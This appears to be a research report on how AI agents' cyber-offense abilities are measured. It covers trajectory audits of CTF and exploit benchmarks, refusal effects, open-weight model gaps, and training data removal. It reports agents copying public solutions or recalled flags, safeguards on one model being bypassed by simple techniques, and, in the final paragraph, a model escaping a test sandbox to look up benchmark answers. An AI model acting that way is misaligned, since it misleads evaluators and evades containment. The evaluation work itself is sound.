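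Reproducing a bug doesn't always establish how severe it is. Anthropic sent curl 45 reports with inputs or scripts for reproducing the problems, but the curl team considered 40 of them not to be vulnerabilities. An expert has to judge whether a bug matters, because that depends on how people use the program.

Auditing the trajectory gives the weakest proof of the four checks because it relies on someone's reading of the record. But it is the only one that shows how the agent got its result, so testers need it most for results that have already passed another check. A simple program can't replace it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried a keyword test on the command that first revealed each flag. The test raised an alarm for 28.2% of flags from real attacks and 29.0% of flags without adequate evidence. The same command can be legitimate analysis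 in one puzzle and just print an exposed flag in another.

### The flags ExploitGym's judges rejected

ExploitGym shows how much an audit can change a score. The seven models captured 575 flags in total, of which the judges accepted 369 and rejected 206 (36%). The judges rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210, which widened Mythos Preview's lead from 16 to 37.

Most of these rejected exploits were real. Wang and colleagues found that the agents had often used a different vulnerability from the one the task specified. Usually they came across a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, they decided the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another. Rejecting these exploits makes sense when measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is. The count of 575 flags is a better measure of whether an agent can break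 into a program at all, although some agents may already have known about old vulnerabilities.

The judges were AI agents, so Wang and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 58 trajectories. Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on all 58, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Claude Code differed on two, and both times it wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag. They disagreed on 19 of 313 cases, which people then settled.

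Only the Claude judge checked the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. It wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 trajectories that people had rejected. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's accepted exploits would be mistakes, which is too few to affect its lead over GPT-5.5.

### Shortcuts and memorised solutions

Milner and colleagues similarly audited CTF results. Six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, at up to $3 each, and obtained 1,056 correct flags. The counts below are calculated from the published shares and categories.

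| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag in its reasoning, and people verified this | 115 | 10.9% |
| The flag was exposed without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| It remembered the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| It guessed, found the flag in leaked context, or left the source unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows, 16.2% of the total, are flags obtained without adequate evidence of the intended skill. The agent isn't always at fault, since some puzzles leave the flag where it can be found without an exploit. Two models judged the trajectories, and security researchers who re-examined a sample agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was real and 86.7% of the verdicts that it wasn't. Milner and colleagues say that even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on very easy puzzles.

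In two of the examples, the environment was broken from the start. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of a Cybench puzzle, so it found the organisers' public solution and copied the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it wrote that the puzzle was well known and gave the correct flag anyway. A tester who checked only the flag would have counted both as successes and missed the broken environments.

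Faults like these may have affected the Cybench results more widely. Cybench had the highest share of flags without adequate evidence, at 31.0%. The median model obtained flags in 36% of its Cybench runs, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The scaffolds and budgets differed, but unreachable targets would help explain both the low success rate and the high share of shortcuts. The 31.0% therefore shouldn't be used to discount other Cybench scores.

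Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's overall score by 17.4% to 22.6%. Although the reductions were similar, they changed the ranking of the six models, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60.

Results from CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark built on live competitions, suggest that memory plays a larger role. Live puzzles have no published solutions for a model to have learned. According to Milner et al.'s summary of the results, agents solved 14.4% of an older, reused set of puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. Some of that gap may be because the live puzzles were harder. Adding web search to one agent raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions. He et al. report that CTFusion detected 71 cases of memorisation and that success fell by 29% without them.

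That is much more than the 1.6% of flags that Milner's team traced to memory or lookup. Differences in the models and puzzles may explain some of the gap, but an audit can also miss remembered methods. If a model remembers a published method and carries it out on the target, the trajectory shows a genuine attack. The 1.6% counts only remembered and copied flags, so it is best read as a minimum. New puzzles are the only good protection against remembered methods.

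### Does more thinking reduce fabrication?

More thinking could reduce or increase false reports. A model that reviews its argument may find a check it overlooked and drop the report, but it may also produce more arguments for its initial conclusion that the flaw is real. None of these studies counted one model's false reports at several effort levels, so the effect of thinking alone is unknown.

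A model can find more real vulnerabilities without its reports becoming more reliable. If extra thinking had raised o3's true reports from 8 to 16 and its false ones from 28 to 56, precision would still be 22%, and the reviewer would have twice as many reports to read.

Field evidence shows that newer systems report fewer nonexistent flaws. Only 4 of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl described no real problem, compared with 28 of the 36 in Heelan's first test. But the newer reports came with ways to reproduce the problem, which suggests that the scanner checks suspected flaws by running the program. Testing may well explain more of the improvement than reasoning does, because a failed attempt to trigger a crash is harder to dismiss than a doubt raised in a chain of thought.

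Persuasive writing may also sometimes substitute for evidence. Stenberg complains that AI reports are far too long, even for simple problems, and that bugs are too readily labeled as vulnerabilities. In the flag audit by Milner and colleagues, 24.8% of the runs without adequate evidence included a reporting step, compared with 1.8% of those with an executed attack. This doesn't show that reasoning caused the extra reporting, since all six models were recent and reasoning effort didn't vary.

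An experiment could measure separately whether higher effort reduces false reports and whether it makes the remaining ones more convincing. Testers would give one model pairs of programs, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw repaired, and run it at low and high effort, with and without the ability to execute code. Any report that the repaired flaw is still there would be false, provided the repair is complete. Reviewers who don't know the effort level would then judge the reports from the text alone. If high effort cut false reports from 28 to 14 but raised the share that reviewers believed from a quarter to half, they would believe seven false reports at either effort level.

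## Testing open-weight and distilled reasoning models

The developer of a closed model can limit how people use it, watch for misuse and withdraw it. An open-weight model's developer permanently loses those options once people have downloaded the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove the model's safeguards.

An open-weight model's score at a default budget is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the model can do, because users can give it more tokens, run it more often or retrain it. For example, security training more than doubled one small model's success rate on privilege escalation. AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models it tested, and it says its results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

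Some of these models are also hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most people will rent access from a hosting provider. Provider errors can then affect test results. Kassianik and colleagues lost six of MiniMax M3's 117 Cybench runs to such errors and counted them as failures, which lowered its score by up to five points.

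### What a higher spending cap adds

Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three runs at each of 39 Cybench puzzles, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. They then rescored the recorded runs with a cap of $0.80, counting any run that had spent more as a failure. The agents didn't know their budget, so they couldn't have planned around it.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
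|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June run | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

Both scores in each row come from the same runs, so a lucky second try can't explain the gains. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained about 7.4 points per doubling of the cap. If that rate continued, it would match GPT-5.5 at a cap of about $4.30, although nobody tested it that far on Cybench. It was still solving new puzzles after more than 800 tool calls, whereas most models levelled off within about 50.

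Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, gained the most from extra spending, so open-weight models don't necessarily gain more than closed ones. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved nearly everything for less than $0.80.

A dollar cap can also make a stronger model look weaker. DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 43.9% with a $0.75 cap, while the cheaper Flash model solved 76.1% at $0.80. Each tool call in Pro's runs cost about ten times as much, so Pro averaged 21 calls and Flash averaged 96. Someone running Pro on their own hardware wouldn't face those prices, so testers should report results by tokens as well as by dollars.

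### How refusals distort the ranking

Closed models often refuse offensive tasks, and Kassianik and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Their software ended a run at the first message that matched a list of refusal phrases or triggered the provider's content filter. The counts of solved runs below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Solved, of 117 runs | Refused | Solved, excluding refusals |
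|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of its runs and solved all the others. Claude Fable 5 refused all its runs before making any tool calls, so its 0% score doesn't measure its skill. Even GPT-5.5's failures were all refusals, so Cybench no longer measures the limit of what that model can do.

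Leaving out the refused runs doesn't give a fair score either, because a model may refuse the harder or more obviously offensive puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues reran the three GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI verified their account. Sol's score rose to 87.2% and Terra's to 85.5%, still well below the 100% and 99% in the table. Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. This reversed the order of the three models, putting Sol first and Luna last.

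The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, since the dates also differed and the provider's systems may have too. Luna's lower score supports their caution, because fewer refusals can't explain a decline, although chance might.

Whether to count refusals depends on what the test is meant to measure. To learn what an ordinary customer can get from a closed model, testers should leave the safeguards on and count refusals as failures. A closed model with its safeguards off is a better baseline for comparing capability, because users can often train refusals out of an open-weight model. If the safeguards stay on, an open-weight model can appear more capable simply because it never refuses.

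### Kimi K3 on harder tasks

Kimi K3 scored 86.3% on Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, 8 points behind GPT-5.5. The gap is much larger on harder tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a joint assessment of K3. They compared it with leading US models whose safeguards they had disabled (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

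One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives credit for each stage of an exploit, from reproducing the crash to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. But K3 never ran arbitrary code, whereas the best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 also made ten attempts at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average and finished once. CyberBinGym, the test of exploiting flaws in compiled programs, gives a third comparison:

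| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cybench puzzles solved | 86.3% | 94.1% |
| CyberBinGym, vulnerabilities recovered | 64 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, runs completed | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CyberBinGym, working exploits | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

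Odds of success, p/(1 − p), are better than percentage points for comparing these gaps, because no model can lead by more than 20 points on a test where the best score is 20%. The closed model's odds are about 2.5 times K3's on Cybench, 4 times on recovering vulnerabilities and 21 times on completing The Last Ones. K3 had no successes on the two exploitation measures, so the ratio there has no upper limit.

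The gap seems to grow with difficulty, but the table is imperfect evidence for this. The closed models differ between rows, and Cybench compresses the gap because GPT-5.5 solved almost every task. CyberBinGym also ran each model in its developer's scaffold, so K3's scaffold may have held it back. UK AISI / CAISI call their results preliminary and say K3's hosting set-up limited which tests they could run.

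Another comparison suggests that how far open-weight models lag depends more on task length and the need for a working exploit than on difficulty in general. On 70 short tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels from novice to expert. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro also lagged further behind on the range than on the short tasks. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The expert-level comparison is also limited, since only eight of the 70 short tasks are at that level.

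Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage scenarios. It had no verified successes in open-ended research on real targets. Irregular concludes that K3 is limited more by poor reliability and efficiency over long runs than by gaps in security knowledge.

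### Whether more compute closes the gap

Repeated attempts could make up for K3's poor reliability on The Last Ones. If its true chance of finishing is 10%, twelve attempts would give it a 72% chance of finishing at least once, about the same as the best closed model's chance in one attempt. But the 10% estimate is weak because it comes from one success in ten attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

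Cheap models make this kind of repetition affordable. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on a range costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

For exploitation, extra compute hasn't been enough so far. In the CyberBinGym tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, K3 used more of everything than the closed models:

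| Model | Calls to the model per task | Hours per task | Cost per task | Working exploits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 487 | 5.8 | $38.34 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 | 286 | 2.1 | $28.11 | 20 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 116 | 1.3 | $14.90 | 6 of 100 |

Even the difference between K3 and Claude Opus 5 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 on McNemar's test). At least one of the three agents exploited each of 22 tasks, so those tasks were possible. On 17 of them, K3 triggered a crash but got no further. In one case, it pursued a part of the program that ordinary input to the target never reaches.

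K3 did, however, produce one working exploit when Wijayadi and colleagues added a description of the flaw to 50 of the tasks. The description led it to an old decompression routine. Without it, the agent had followed other ideas and failed after several hundred calls to the model.

Results on AISI's short tasks give some evidence that a larger token budget leaves the gap between open-weight and closed models unchanged. AISI first compared the models with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the cap to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Both groups presumably improved with the larger budget.

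More compute can compensate for a model's low reliability but does much less to extend its reach. A tester can find out which of the two is limiting an open-weight model by running it many times on a few hard tasks. If 30 attempts at a task all fail at the same step, more compute is unlikely to help, while even two successes would show that the task is within reach.

### Newer results from GLM-5.3

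Results for open-weight models go out of date quickly. In November 2025, NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cyber tasks. In July 2026, K3 was reported to have written no exploits on ExploitBench, but by September another open-weight model could write them.

That model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model can build complete exploits without human help. They also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they note that CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

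Two later assessments agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open model.

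Closed models have advanced too, so open-weight models still trail them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

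### What distillation passes on

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the task, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gives it. The loss is low when the student considers the teacher's text likely.

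Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about a task it always fails. Distillation avoids this problem because the student can learn from a teacher's successful attempt at a task the student could never have solved alone. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it sees only the situations that the examples cover.

In the privilege-escalation experiment by Normann and colleagues, described earlier, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions nearly doubled its success rate, and the training helped more when the examples included the stronger model's reasoning. But the small model still mostly failed on the container weaknesses that the training had left out, because it had learned methods for familiar situations without gaining the stronger model's wider knowledge.

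*Cyber-Zero* reports another paired result, in which training on trajectories written by other models improved Qwen3-32B's score on CTF tasks. Both experiments used training examples from security work. Many distilled reasoning models instead learn from a teacher's reasoning on mathematics, code and general questions, and it is less clear how much that training helps with security tasks.

The small model that Kong and colleagues trained for penetration testing was one of these. DeepSeek had made it by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on R1's reasoning. Before any security training, it solved three of 40 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved two with thinking switched on and one attempt at each. Solving one more task with three times as many attempts is no evidence that R1's reasoning helped. Alibaba had also trained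 Qwen3-8B partly on the outputs of larger models, so this doesn't compare a distilled model with an undistilled one.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason K3 is weak at exploitation. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of US models, those models' refusals would have left few examples of exploitation to learn from. Some closed models also hide their full reasoning, and the results from Normann and colleagues suggest that this reasoning is a valuable part of a training example.

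Distillation is a plausible explanation for the gap, but less reinforcement learning or a weaker base model could also produce it. The joint assessment can't separate these causes because it didn't include a version of K3 trained without distillation. A better test would train two copies of one base model, one on a teacher's general reasoning and the other by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then compare them on exploitation at several levels of inference compute. K3's successor became much better at exploitation after further training, which is some evidence against a fixed limit.

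### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

That successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of types of tasks, according to Moonshot's product site, Kimi. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software as this training increased. It decided to remove security-related data before releasing the weights so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

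Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final one. The company removed both but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard defences switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run arbitrary code.

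Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including one for the rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---:|---:|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% | 19 |
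| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the data, the model solved two fewer of the 21 tasks, which could easily be luck (p = 0.66 on Fisher's test). Even if it had solved four fewer of 42, the lowest possible p-value on McNemar's test would be 0.125. The improvement from K3 to the released model is much clearer, with ten more of the 21 tasks solved (p = 0.004).

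Allowing three attempts may also have hidden some of the loss. If every task were equally hard, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. The filtering may therefore have made the model less reliable without making many tasks impossible for it. For a user who can retry freely, whether the model can solve a task at all matters more than how often it succeeds.

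These results are direct evidence on whether offensive skill comes from general ability or from security training. Moonshot's comparison is close to the experiment proposed earlier, in which a developer trains two copies of a model, one with security tasks and one without. K3 solved seven tasks before the full training and 12 more after it, and it still solved ten of those 12 when Moonshot left the security data out. General training in coding and reasoning seems to have been enough for most of the improvement.

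The result suggests that a model that already has some security knowledge can become much better at exploitation through general training. It doesn't show that reasoning alone produces the skill, because K3 already solved a third of the tasks and its successor probably kept much of what K3 knew about security. Some security material may also have escaped the filter, since ordinary code and bug reports contain a lot of it. A stronger test would train a model without security material from the beginning, but that would be far more expensive.

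The 81% is also hard to compare with other exploitation scores. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, at least for K3. Moonshot also chose the tasks and ran the models itself. The most useful next test would be for UK AISI or CAISI to run K3.1 Pro on the 41 ExploitBench flaws that K3 failed to exploit.

Anyone testing the released weights should also isolate them carefully. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Even a contained test would measure only the model as Moonshot released it, and users can train it further. Moonshot's figures don't show how much security data would restore the two lost tasks.
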